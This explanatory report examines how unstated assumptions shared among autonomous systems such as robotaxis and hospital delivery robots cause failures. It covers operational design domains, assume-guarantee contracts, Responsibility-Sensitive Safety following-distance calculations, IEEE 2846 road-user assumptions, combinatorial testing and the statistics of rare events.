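# Hidden shared assumptions among autonomous systems, and how they fail outside the conditions the systems were designed for

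## What shared assumptions and design envelopes are

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines an autonomous system as a system of software, machines and people that can act with little or no human supervision. Examples include robotaxis, delivery drones, hospital robots and software agents. Many of these systems now work on the same streets and in the same buildings, though different companies build them. Each design rests on assumptions, which are conditions the designers take as given, such as a level floor, a working network or a person who will answer a call for help. Designers write down some of these assumptions but not others, often because nobody on the project has ever seen them fail.

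A hidden assumption is a condition that a system needs in order to work properly but that no specification, test or monitor states. For example, a drone delivery depends on the parcel staying where the drone leaves it. A drone can drop a parcel in the right spot in a garden, and the delivery still goes wrong if the garden slopes. *Toward Methods and Tools for Critical Examination of Disparate Systems* (Marron and Harel, 2026) examines videos of drone deliveries, and in one of them a parcel rolled downhill. The video can't show whether the drone's makers had ever written this condition down.

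Harel, Aßmann and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems*, define hidden assumptions more widely, according to who is unaware of them. Some assumptions are undocumented, yet everyone on the project would describe them correctly if asked. Some are recorded in code or papers that the customer never sees. Others have been missed by developers, customers and users despite diligent work, and are the hardest to find because there is no one to ask. An assumption that everybody knew at the start of a project can also be forgotten as people change jobs.

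Leaving assumptions unstated is often sensible, because documenting and testing every one would take more work than it is worth. Harel and colleagues mention business software that stops and shows an error message, assuming that someone in the office will deal with it, and cheap gadgets that were not designed for bright sunlight. These assumptions cause problems when nobody is in the office or the gadget is used outdoors.

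A system's design envelope is the set of conditions, stated or not, in which its designers built it to work. A shared assumption is a premise that two or more systems depend on, whether it is built into each separately or built into one as a premise about another.

### Two robots at a door

An invented example shows how two machines can each meet their specification but fail as a pair. Two firms supply delivery robots to the same hospital, where the doorway between the pharmacy and the wards is wide enough for only one robot at a time. Both firms have written the same two rules: if something is at the doorway or in it, stop a metre short and wait until it has gone through; if the doorway is clear, proceed. Each firm tests its robot among nurses and porters. The robot waits for a nurse to walk through, then follows. It never blocks anyone or hits anything, so it passes the test.

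One evening two robots arrive at the doorway from opposite sides. Each detects an object, stops a metre short and waits, until a porter pushes one aside. Neither robot has a fault, and both logs show correct behaviour. The waiting rule works only if whatever the robot meets at the door eventually goes through. People do, so the rule worked in the tests, but neither firm wrote that condition down. A test with a second robot would have quickly exposed it, but neither firm saw a reason to run one.

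If one firm reprograms its robot to go first, the pair works, but if the other firm makes the same repair in the same week, the robots collide in the doorway. A time limit, such as going after ten seconds, has the same flaw when both firms choose the same limit. A rule that treats the two robots differently does work, for instance one that gives priority to the robot leaving the pharmacy. Such a rule describes how the two robots interact, so it has no natural place in either firm's specification.

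### Three forms of shared assumption

Many systems can depend on the same assumption about the world. Harel and colleagues cite the year-2000 problem. Programmers who had never met one another stored years as two digits, which works as long as every year begins with 19. When a shared assumption fails, many units fail at once, and adding more units of the same design does not help. The robotaxis that stalled together in the San Francisco blackout are at least partly an example. Testing one car at one dark traffic light can reveal the weakness, but not what happens to a city when every car has it.

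A system can also depend on an assumption about another machine or a person. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because, according to Harel and colleagues, the design relied on interacting software components using the same units of measurement. Hodge and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a module calculates air temperature in Celsius but the system around it uses Fahrenheit. Each part may work correctly by itself while the connection between them fails. Connections to people are harder to specify. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (2022) describes human behaviour under unforeseen circumstances as largely unpredictable, and a machine is most likely to need a person in those circumstances.

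Sometimes two systems each leave a case to the other, as the hospital robots do. Harel and colleagues find a similar gap in the diagrams that engineers draw of a machine's states. An arrow in such a diagram shows the machine passing from one state to the next in a single step, but a real machine takes time to change and may be interrupted on the way. The arrow carries the assumption that the interruption needs no handling, or that some other part of the system handles it. If the designers of the other part assume the same, nobody handles the interruption. A fault detector inside a component can't detect this, because each component is doing its job.

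Real failures can mix these forms. For example, each car in a fleet might call a control room when it meets a situation it cannot resolve. Each car depends on somebody being free to answer, which is an assumption about a person. The whole fleet shares that assumption, and a single event can make every car call in the same minute.

Engineers have long called the failure of several units from one cause a common-cause failure. Such failures defeat redundancy, the practice of fitting a spare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car has two braking computers and that each fails on one trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both computers fail on one trip in 100 million. Now suppose that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a sensor reading that neither program can process. Both then fail on about one trip in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Designers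 can easily introduce a common cause without noticing. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that autonomous systems depend on deep supply chains and open-source software, and that they inherit the weaknesses of their components. Two products from rival firms may contain the same component and so share its weaknesses.

### The vocabulary of driving automation

Most of the other terms come from road vehicles, and engineers take them from the *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually cited as J3016, published by the engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under defined conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system can also bring the vehicle to safety without that person. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere, and in any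 weather, that a typically skilled human driver could. SAE International (2026) published a revised edition in September 2026 with new short descriptions of the levels, but the definitions below are from the April 2021 edition.

The written part of a driving automation system's design envelope is its operational design domain, or ODD: the operating conditions under which the system or one of its features is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles an hour.

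Fallback is the response when the system can no longer carry out its task because something relevant has failed or the vehicle has left its ODD. At Level 3, a person takes over the driving or stops the car. At Level 4, the system itself must reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder or halt in its lane. The definition applies to a single vehicle, so it does not settle whether a street full of halted vehicles is also in a state of minimal risk.

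Fallback also relies on assumptions. SAE International explicitly states the main one at Level 3, which is that a qualified and receptive person is available. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after it asks that person to intervene. Someone who has fallen asleep in the driver's seat still counts as the "fallback-ready user", because the levels describe what the manufacturer intended, not actual behaviour. However, what the person needs in order to succeed may not be written down. At Levels 4 and 5, fallback requires a driving system that still works after the failure. If it does not, the vehicle may have only a cruder function that brings it to a controlled stop in its path.

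Remote assistance is information or advice that a human at a distance gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant does not drive the vehicle. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. An industry programme, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026), calls remote assistance "an important operational function" for Level 4 and 5 vehicles and has issued a common baseline for training and assessing the staff who provide it.

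SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because it obscures whether a vehicle depends on outside entities for important functions. SAE calls vehicles with this dependence "cooperative". Most researchers and the general public still say "autonomous", so the dependence remains easy to overlook.

### Why the written domain is always smaller

An ODD is a list of conditions, and every real system depends on more conditions than its list contains. Leaving a condition out makes the ODD admit more situations, including some the system can't handle. If the hospital robots' ODD requires only indoor use, level floors and doorways at least 90 centimetres wide, the pharmacy door meets every condition, yet the robots still get stuck there. Under SAE International's wording, a feature works as designed "only when" all the variables in its ODD meet their criteria, so meeting the criteria is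 necessary but may not be sufficient.

Part of the gap comes from language, because any term on the list groups different things together. Harel and colleagues give the example of a specification that mentions road lanes without giving widths, which may imply that the same behaviour suits lanes of every width. Rules for city driving also rest on the unwritten assumption that other road users do not fly, and a document that included every assumption of this sort would be endless.

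Another source of hidden assumptions is defining the operational design domain too narrowly. In *Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Autonomous Systems*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) observe that people typically think of a boundary on a map and some obvious weather. Their list also includes the delay and reliability of communications, the freshness of map data, temporary traffic rules for a hurricane evacuation, and the customs by which vehicles and people negotiate who goes first. Considering the last item would have revealed the hospital robots' hidden assumption. A team that worked through the list would have fewer hidden assumptions but would still have some, since "customs" also covers many different things. *Road Vehicles*, a standard for specifying ODDs, gives such lists a common format but doesn't make them complete.

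The environment also changes after the list is finished. *Assured Autonomy* describes operating environments that nobody can clearly bound and that may change suddenly. When new kinds of machines arrive in the hospital corridor, the old specification doesn't cover them.

A system that uses machine learning can fail without leaving its written ODD. Hodge and colleagues describe the ODD as one region of the real world and the trained model as an approximation of that region. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign lies outside the ODD. The model may also fail to recognize a rare European sign, which lies inside the ODD, if the training images contain too few examples of it. It may miss other European signs because of how its developers tuned the training.

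Manufacturers sometimes draw an ODD tighter than their technology requires, and SAE International notes that revenue and risk management can shape the limits. Tighter geographic limits do little to protect against conditions the ODD leaves out. For example, a car that stays within one profitable district still depends on the mobile network there.

Under guidance from the University of York, developers making a safety argument should show that a vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. All three depend on someone having defined the conditions. A runtime monitor checks during operation that a stated assumption still holds, so it cannot check one that nobody stated.

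### Kinds of evidence

Theory, controlled experiments, accident investigations, records of deployed systems and surveys of engineers each provide different information about these failures. A proof applies to every system that meets its definitions but doesn't show how often failures occur. Experimenters can change one factor at a time, though they have to simplify the setting first. Accident investigators reconstruct failures in detail, but only after something has gone wrong, so their reports rarely cover assumptions that have held so far. Operators' records cover normal operation as well as failures, limited to the categories the operators chose to log. Surveys collect engineers' descriptions of their work, which may differ from what they do.

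The methods also have hidden assumptions, which is the best reason to read their results together. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a robotic arm for capturing debris in space. The researchers formalised 20 requirements, on matters such as choosing a grasping point and avoiding collisions. They verified the system by static analysis of its design and with monitors while it ran, and tested it in simulation and on a physical testbed. The monitors detected faults that the researchers had injected. The testbed showed gaps between what the hardware could do and requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation, where the arm had whatever abilities its programmers gave it.

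## Theory: stating what one system assumes about another

The hospital robots got stuck because each one relied on whatever it met at the door to go through, and neither specification included that condition. Computer scientists write such conditions formally as assume-guarantee contracts. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Damm and colleagues, 2018) brings several versions of the idea into one mathematical theory.

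### What a contract is

A contract is a pair (A, G), where A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if they behave that way. Formally, A and G are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete history of everything the model tracks, such as the positions of both robots at every moment of an evening. A contains every history in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and G contains every history in which the component does its job.

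A component M is also a set, containing every history it allows. It satisfies the contract when every history in both M and A is also in G, written M ∩ A ⊆ G. The contract requires nothing of histories outside A, so a robot whose contract assumes level floors does not break it by rolling down a ramp. Any component would therefore satisfy a contract whose assumption never holds. To rule this out, the theory also requires that the component be used only in surroundings where A holds.

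Contracts let people divide up work. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) addresses long supply chains, in which a manufacturer gives parts of a design to outside suppliers and still needs the parts to work together. *Contract-Based Reasoning* (Quinton, Graf and Passerone, 2010) describes the aim that if every part satisfies its own contract, the assembled system satisfies the contract for the whole. To achieve this, an engineer has to work out what the separate contracts imply together.

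### Composing two contracts

Suppose a delivery robot has a scanner from one supplier and brakes from another. The scanner's contract assumes a lit corridor and guarantees that the scanner will report any obstacle within 0.2 seconds. The brakes' contract assumes that reports arrive within 0.2 seconds and that the floor is level, and it guarantees that the robot will stop a metre short of the obstacle.

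The joint guarantee is G₁ and G₂ together. The joint assumption is shorter than the two lists of assumptions combined, because the scanner supplies the prompt reports that the brakes need. The robot's surroundings only have to provide a lit corridor and a level floor.

In general, the joint assumption is the weakest A, meaning the one that excludes the fewest histories, that meets two conditions. A together with G₁ must ensure A₂, and A together with G₂ must ensure A₁. If the engineer first writes each guarantee in its full conditional form, "G holds, or else A failed", the answer is:

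A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ not (G₁ ∩ G₂)

In words, either both original assumptions hold or a component has broken its contract. The second possibility makes little difference in practice, because it never occurs when the components satisfy their contracts.

### When circular reasoning works

The brakes depend on the scanner, but not the other way around. The analysis is harder when each system depends on the other. Suppose the two robot firms now write the missing condition into their contracts. Each robot assumes that the other will eventually go through the doorway, and guarantees that it will then go through as well. Each assumption matches the other robot's guarantee, but that doesn't show that both robots will get through. If both wait forever, neither has broken its contract, because each robot's assumption has failed.

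The composition formula avoids this mistake. For these two contracts, it gives the joint guarantee that either both robots go through or neither does, and the joint assumption that at least one goes through. Something outside the pair therefore has to get one robot moving, as the porter did.

Circular reasoning is sound when each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. Suppose two robots approach each other in a wide corridor. Each guarantees that it will be on its own side at the next moment if the other has kept to its side so far. Both start on the correct sides, so both guarantees apply, and both robots are still on their own sides at the next moment. By induction, the same holds at every later moment, so neither robot ever crosses the middle.

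The argument fails if each robot guarantees to keep to its side only at the instants when the other does. Both could then cross at the same instant without breaking their contracts. The argument also fails at the doorway, where the guarantee is that something will eventually happen. A robot that is still waiting could still go through later, so there is no first moment at which it breaks its contract.

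### Assumptions that a proof misses

If an engineer leaves a necessary condition out of A, the proof sometimes fails and reveals the omission. For example, if the model includes steep floors and A allows them, nobody can prove that the robot always stops a metre short. But if the model has no variable for slope, every floor in it is level and the proof succeeds. That proof is correct for the model but does not cover ramps. The assumption that floors are level comes from the choice of what to model, so reading the contract will not reveal it.

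Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, describe a hypothetical automated car passing a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The car's specification does not mention areas hidden from view, so the car may drive too fast to stop in time. Once the developers add hidden areas to the specification, they can derive further requirements, such as labelling those areas in the data used to train the car's software.

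### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is in effect a contract stating what a self-driving car assumes about other drivers. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They observe that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. For example, a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway cannot stop a neighbour from hitting it. They therefore aim for a car that never causes a crash, provided that others behave within reasonable limits.

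RSS states five common-sense rules mathematically. They cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in recklessly, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding a crash when the car can do so without causing another. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes the formalised rules as a contract imposed on each vehicle, whatever software it runs. Each rule pairs a condition with a "proper response", and no collision follows if the condition holds when the response begins.

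For one car following another, the condition is a minimum gap. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule assumes it can, at a rate B. The rear car takes a time t to respond and may be accelerating at a rate a until then. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, which is lower than B. If the rear car's speed is v and the front car's is w, the minimum gap is:

d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − w² / 2B

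The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last term, the front car's braking distance, is subtracted because the front car also moves forward while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. The terms are 10, 0.4, 57.8 and 25 metres. Adding the first three and subtracting the last gives a required gap of 43.2 metres. The table shows how this distance changes with the assumptions.

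| Response time | Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| 1.0 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 68.2 m |
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 100.9 m |

The safety proof is an induction like the one for the corridor. The rear car starts with a safe gap. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the car makes the proper response, and the formula ensures that it doesn't hit the front car before the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If it stops, it must wait for a safe gap before moving again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly, there would be no crashes, an outcome they call "utopia".

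A car usually has several neighbours, so its obligations to them must be compatible. Under RSS, each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car stays within the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached quickly from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

The last row of the table shows what happens when an assumption is false. Suppose the road is slippery and the rear car can brake at only 2 m/s², but its software still uses 4. The car keeps a gap of 43.2 metres, which satisfies its rule, but it needs 100.9 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car can hit it at about 15 metres per second, or 55 km/h, after the front car has stopped. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a wrong figure for how hard the rear car itself could brake on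 that road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow, but the car must then know which values apply. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) examines this difficulty. Driving conditions vary so widely that values cautious enough for the worst of them would leave a car little freedom to move. The paper considers dividing the operational design domain into smaller domains. A car could then use the values for the domain it is in, but it might misidentify that domain.

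Some assumptions concern how the cases fit together. When two cars drive towards each other in one lane, RSS makes both responsible for braking. With the first row's figures for both cars, each needs 68.2 metres to stop, so the safe gap is 136.3 metres and each car relies on the other to stop within its half. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the distance rules for cars driving in the same direction and in opposite directions. It treats the two cases separately because it assumes that a car must stop and change gear to pass from one to the other. However, a car can start moving backward without a gear change, as in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of a car that slows down on a hill and rolls into the one behind. Readers can find this exception because the paper states its assumption.

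### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to assume

RSS is one company's proposal. In April 2022, IEEE, a professional association that issues engineering standards, published IEEE 2846, which does not depend on any particular safety model. It lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider. In an overview from that January, IEEE (2022) explains the need for these assumptions with the example of a pedestrian on the pavement. A driver doesn't plan for the pedestrian to leap sideways into the road at any moment, but does plan for "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the standard defines as technically possible and "with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

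The assumptions take the form of limits on movement, which depend on the situation:

- For a road user ahead, the developer must assume a maximum rate of braking.
- For one behind, the assumptions are a maximum acceleration, a minimum rate of braking and a maximum response time.
- For one alongside, they include a maximum sideways speed and acceleration.
- For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include a maximum speed and a maximum rate of turning.

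The scenarios also include people who cross against the signal, drivers who ignore right of way at a junction, and road users hidden behind a bus or a bend. Nolte and colleagues' pedestrian between parked cars resembles the last of these, so a developer who worked through the list might have caught the omission. IEEE describes the scenarios as building blocks, not an exhaustive list.

The standard's assumptions are based on the properties that govern how each type of road user moves in each scenario. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) explains that a property is included if it could bring the road user closer to the automated vehicle. Sideways acceleration meets this condition for a cyclist alongside the vehicle but not for a car directly behind it.

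IEEE's working group places errors of perception and prediction outside the standard's scope and says that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car could therefore assume a reasonable maximum speed for pedestrians and still hit one that its cameras had missed.

### Where the numbers come from

The listed assumptions are inequalities with symbols instead of numbers, so developers have to choose the values. A few regulations supply a value. According to IEEE's overview, German rules allow an automated vehicle to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². Published values for other quantities vary widely. IEEE's review of 30 technical documents found maximum pedestrian speeds from 1.8 metres per second for walking in a laboratory to 12.4 for running across a junction, which is about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters.

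Developers can also take limits from recorded traffic. Certad and colleagues used almost three hours of drone footage of 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users on a university campus in Aachen. They set each limit at the most extreme value in the footage. The hardest braking by a vehicle ahead, in 328 cases, was about 2 m/s², a fifth of the German figure. Their limit for pedestrians walking ahead of a car came from three cases, and they warn that it may not be representative. A maximum from a short recording mostly shows that nothing more extreme happened during those hours, and extending the recording could only raise it.

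De Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, start instead from how often real traffic may exceed the limit. They wanted to give a precise meaning to a United Nations regulation that forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. Twenty drivers covered a set route in an instrumented car for a total of 63 hours, during which a vehicle ahead slowed down 1,300 times, or about 20.6 times an hour. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to these events and looked for limits that traffic would exceed at a chosen rate.

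If traffic may exceed the limits once in ten hours, the limit on average braking is 3.01 m/s². If it may exceed them only once in 100 hours, the limit rises to 5.41 m/s². A second statistical method, which uses only the hardest tenth of the braking events, gives 2.34 and 3.36 m/s². The same drives thus produce four limits, the largest more than twice the smallest, partly because the first method also limits the vehicles' speeds. The once-in-100-hours limits are extrapolated from only 63 hours of data. All four limits apply to average braking over a whole manoeuvre, so they can't be used directly in the RSS formula, which requires a maximum.

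Rare exceptions add up across a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, and traffic exceeds the limits assumed in their safety proof once in every 100 hours of driving. The fleet would meet about 100 events a day that the proof doesn't cover, though most might be harmless.

IEEE (2024) has since issued a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, that gives developers methods for choosing values for these assumptions, updating them as a traffic situation develops and validating the choice. Someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

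### For and against explicit contracts

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for proof partly because testing on the road would take too long. They estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they assume that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. A proof about the driving rule applies to every car that follows the rule, even after its software changes, but engineers still have to verify that the software follows it.

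One objection is that a contract only moves the problem into the choice of A. The proof that a car never hits the one ahead is short, but it remains uncertain how hard the car ahead can brake, how slippery the road is and whether the sensors have detected that car. A contract might make matters worse if people read "proved safe" and overlook the conditions.

In defense of RSS, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states that ensuring future safety is impossible without suitable assumptions about other vehicles. A rule can, however, reduce a question about the future to a condition the car can check now, such as the size of the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that if the rule assumes no limit on how hard the car ahead might brake, it must treat every moving car as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally.

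This reply justifies having an A but doesn't show that any particular A is complete. Writing it down helps in a more limited way, because people can then measure a stated braking limit, argue about it and change it, and a runtime monitor can check some stated assumptions on the road. Nolte and colleagues recommend that developers document their assumptions and keep validating them throughout a system's life, because developers cannot foresee every situation. They say the operator may have to ground the fleet if evidence from the road shows that an assumption was wrong and the risk is severe.

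Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, so that everyone knows what they may assume about everyone else. If two cars met head-on, for example, each would know how hard the other is supposed to brake. But each value would also become a shared assumption. If regulators set the braking figure too high for icy roads, every car that used it would follow too closely when the roads froze.

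## Theory: why the assumptions cannot all be listed in advance

Four arguments, not all equally strong, suggest that nobody can list every hidden assumption before a system goes into service. Such a list would be the obvious remedy, since people can check and correct an assumption once it is written down. The arguments are that conditions combine in too many ways, that the dangerous ones are too rare to observe, that some assumptions are invisible as long as they hold, and that others stop being true after the designers have finished the list.

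### Too many combinations

Suppose the designers of a delivery robot describe its surroundings with 20 attributes, such as lighting, floor surface and type of doorway, and give each attribute five possible values. This makes 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, situations. A simulator that ran a thousand tests a second would need about 3,000 years to cover them all.

Engineers therefore test combinations of only a few attributes at a time. Twenty attributes with five values each form 190 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 190 of them. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) describes a factory system with 20 controls and ten settings for each, where 180 carefully chosen tests cover every pair of settings. The 20 attributes here have only five values each, so 180 tests are more than enough.

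Here is a small example, with three attributes that have two values each:

| Test | Floor | Lights | At the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | on | nurse |
| 2 | dry | off | robot |
| 3 | wet | on | robot |
| 4 | wet | off | nurse |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values, so four tests cover every pair, although there are eight possible situations. But the robot would pass all four tests if it failed only when it met another robot on a wet floor in the dark. The tests of the factory system cover a smaller share of three-way combinations. Any three controls there have 1,000 combinations of settings, so 180 tests can include at most 18% of them. For any four controls, the tests can include at most 1.8%.

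Some real faults need several conditions at once. Kuhn and colleagues cite a study of 15 years of medical-device recalls that found an error requiring four: the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had elapsed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. Such faults are uncommon. Other studies concluded that testing all pairs of values could find between 50 and 97% of software faults. In a web server, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and almost 90% involved three or fewer. Kuhn and colleagues had not yet seen a fault that needed seven conditions.

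NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the American standards institute, calls this pattern the interaction rule. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six attributes, which it calls "effectively exhaustive". The number of tests remains manageable. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* (2008) lists 6,015 tests to cover every four-way combination of 20 attributes with six values each, and 13,390 for 140 such attributes.

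The figure of 95 trillion therefore exaggerates the difficulty, at least for conventional programs, where only a few conditions together typically trigger a faulty piece of code. Systems that use machine learning are harder to test this way. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that they will always make some mistakes, so testers need to know how often, and combinatorial tests ignore how common each situation is. He imagines a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test of 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures, 86% on the opposite mix, and 90.7% on the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, claim only that ideas from combinatorial testing "can add confidence" for autonomous systems.

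Combinatorial tests also cover only the attributes that somebody has listed, divided up in the way that person chose. *M³-Test* (2026) gives an example from programs that answer questions about pictures. If testers treat each altered picture and each altered question as a single value, full pairwise coverage requires trying every picture with every question. If they instead describe each alteration by its type and strength, a smaller set of tests also achieves full pairwise coverage but leaves out some of those combinations.

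Listing assumptions is different from listing situations, because one assumption can exclude many situations. For example, "the floor is level" excludes every situation with a slope. The designers could write a short and complete list of assumptions if they knew which conditions mattered, but finding that out is harder.

### Events too rare to observe

One way to find out is to run the system and see what goes wrong. A result called the rule of three shows how little a clean record proves. Suppose an event has a probability p of happening in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials pass without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p, at 95% confidence, is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

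(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has not seen a particular complication in 100 operations can rule out only rates above about 3%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, make the same calculation for driverless cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur, estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same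 cars. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the rule of three, their true death rate could still have been 200 times that of human drivers.

The argument is weaker for more common events. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles of driving could be enough to demonstrate acceptable rates of injuries and crashes. The argument also concerns approval in advance, which *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, illustrates by comparing cars with airliners. Regulators can see afterwards that most types of airliner have had few accidents, but they must decide whether a new type will be as safe before it has carried any passengers.

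Total mileage overstates how well a hidden assumption has been tested. Only the miles cars drove during blackouts show how they behave in one, and there may be none. Ordinary days do put a loose upper limit on how often blackouts happen. After 1,000 days without a blackout, that limit is 3/1,000 a day, or about one a year.

Researchers can simulate rare events instead of waiting for them to occur. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues developed a method that searches a simulation for dangerous events and estimates how often they happen. However, the estimate applies to the simulated world, which contains only the conditions its programmers included. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, objects that simulation "only tests things you have thought of".

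### A long list of rare surprises

Koopman also asks what developers gain by fixing the problems they do find. He compares two imaginary cases. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average, so developers see about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles of testing.

In one case there are 100 types of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The developers see each type about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the other case there are 100,000 types, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The developers see only about 1% of the types, nearly all of them once. Even if they fix every type they see, about 99,000 remain, and the average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

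More generally, suppose type i occurs at a rate rᵢ per mile. The probability that it has not appeared after T miles is e^(−rᵢT), so the expected rate of surprises from types nobody has seen is:

Σ rᵢ e^(−rᵢT)

With 100,000 equally rare types, the developers would have to drive about 69 billion miles to halve the original rate.

Nobody has established which case is closer to real traffic. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", the statistical term for a distribution with very many rare events. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) reports that one simple heavy-tailed formula fits risky driving in datasets from several continents. This supports the general idea, but the paper measures vehicle behavior and does not count types of surprise.

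Developers can estimate the rate at which new types will appear from their own records, by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the miles driven. This is the Good–Turing estimate, and it works because the expected number of types seen exactly once in T miles is T times the rate in the formula above. In a billion miles, almost none of the 100 common types would appear exactly once, while about 990 of the 100,000 rare types would.

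This estimate depends on how someone groups surprises into types. A cow and a moose on the road might be one type or two. Koopman also assumes in his arithmetic that each fix removes exactly one type, but a car that slows down for anything it cannot identify may handle thousands of types. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly concludes that vehicles need a way to detect that they are facing a surprise.

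Fixes can also be less effective than assumed in the arithmetic. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. He adds that a situation may surprise a system even if nothing in it is unusual. A car that can recognise a person, a pole and a stop sign still has to respond differently to a person resting a hand on a fixed sign than to a road worker holding a portable one.

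### Assumptions that have always held

A long enough test will probably include a rare event, but its results will never reveal an assumption that holds throughout the test. The hospital robots in the earlier example might be able to get through the doorway whatever they meet there, or only if whatever they meet goes through first. As long as they meet only people, who go first, both explanations predict the same log, so even ten thousand successful trips don't make either more likely.

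Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who studied how large programs change, argued in the late 1980s that such assumptions are unavoidable. A program is finite, but the world in which it runs has unlimited detail. Programmers in effect assume that everything they leave out does not matter, so the program contains an unlimited number of assumptions, most of which nobody consciously made. Under his principle of software uncertainty, the outcome of running such a program in the real world is inherently uncertain, however well it has worked before.

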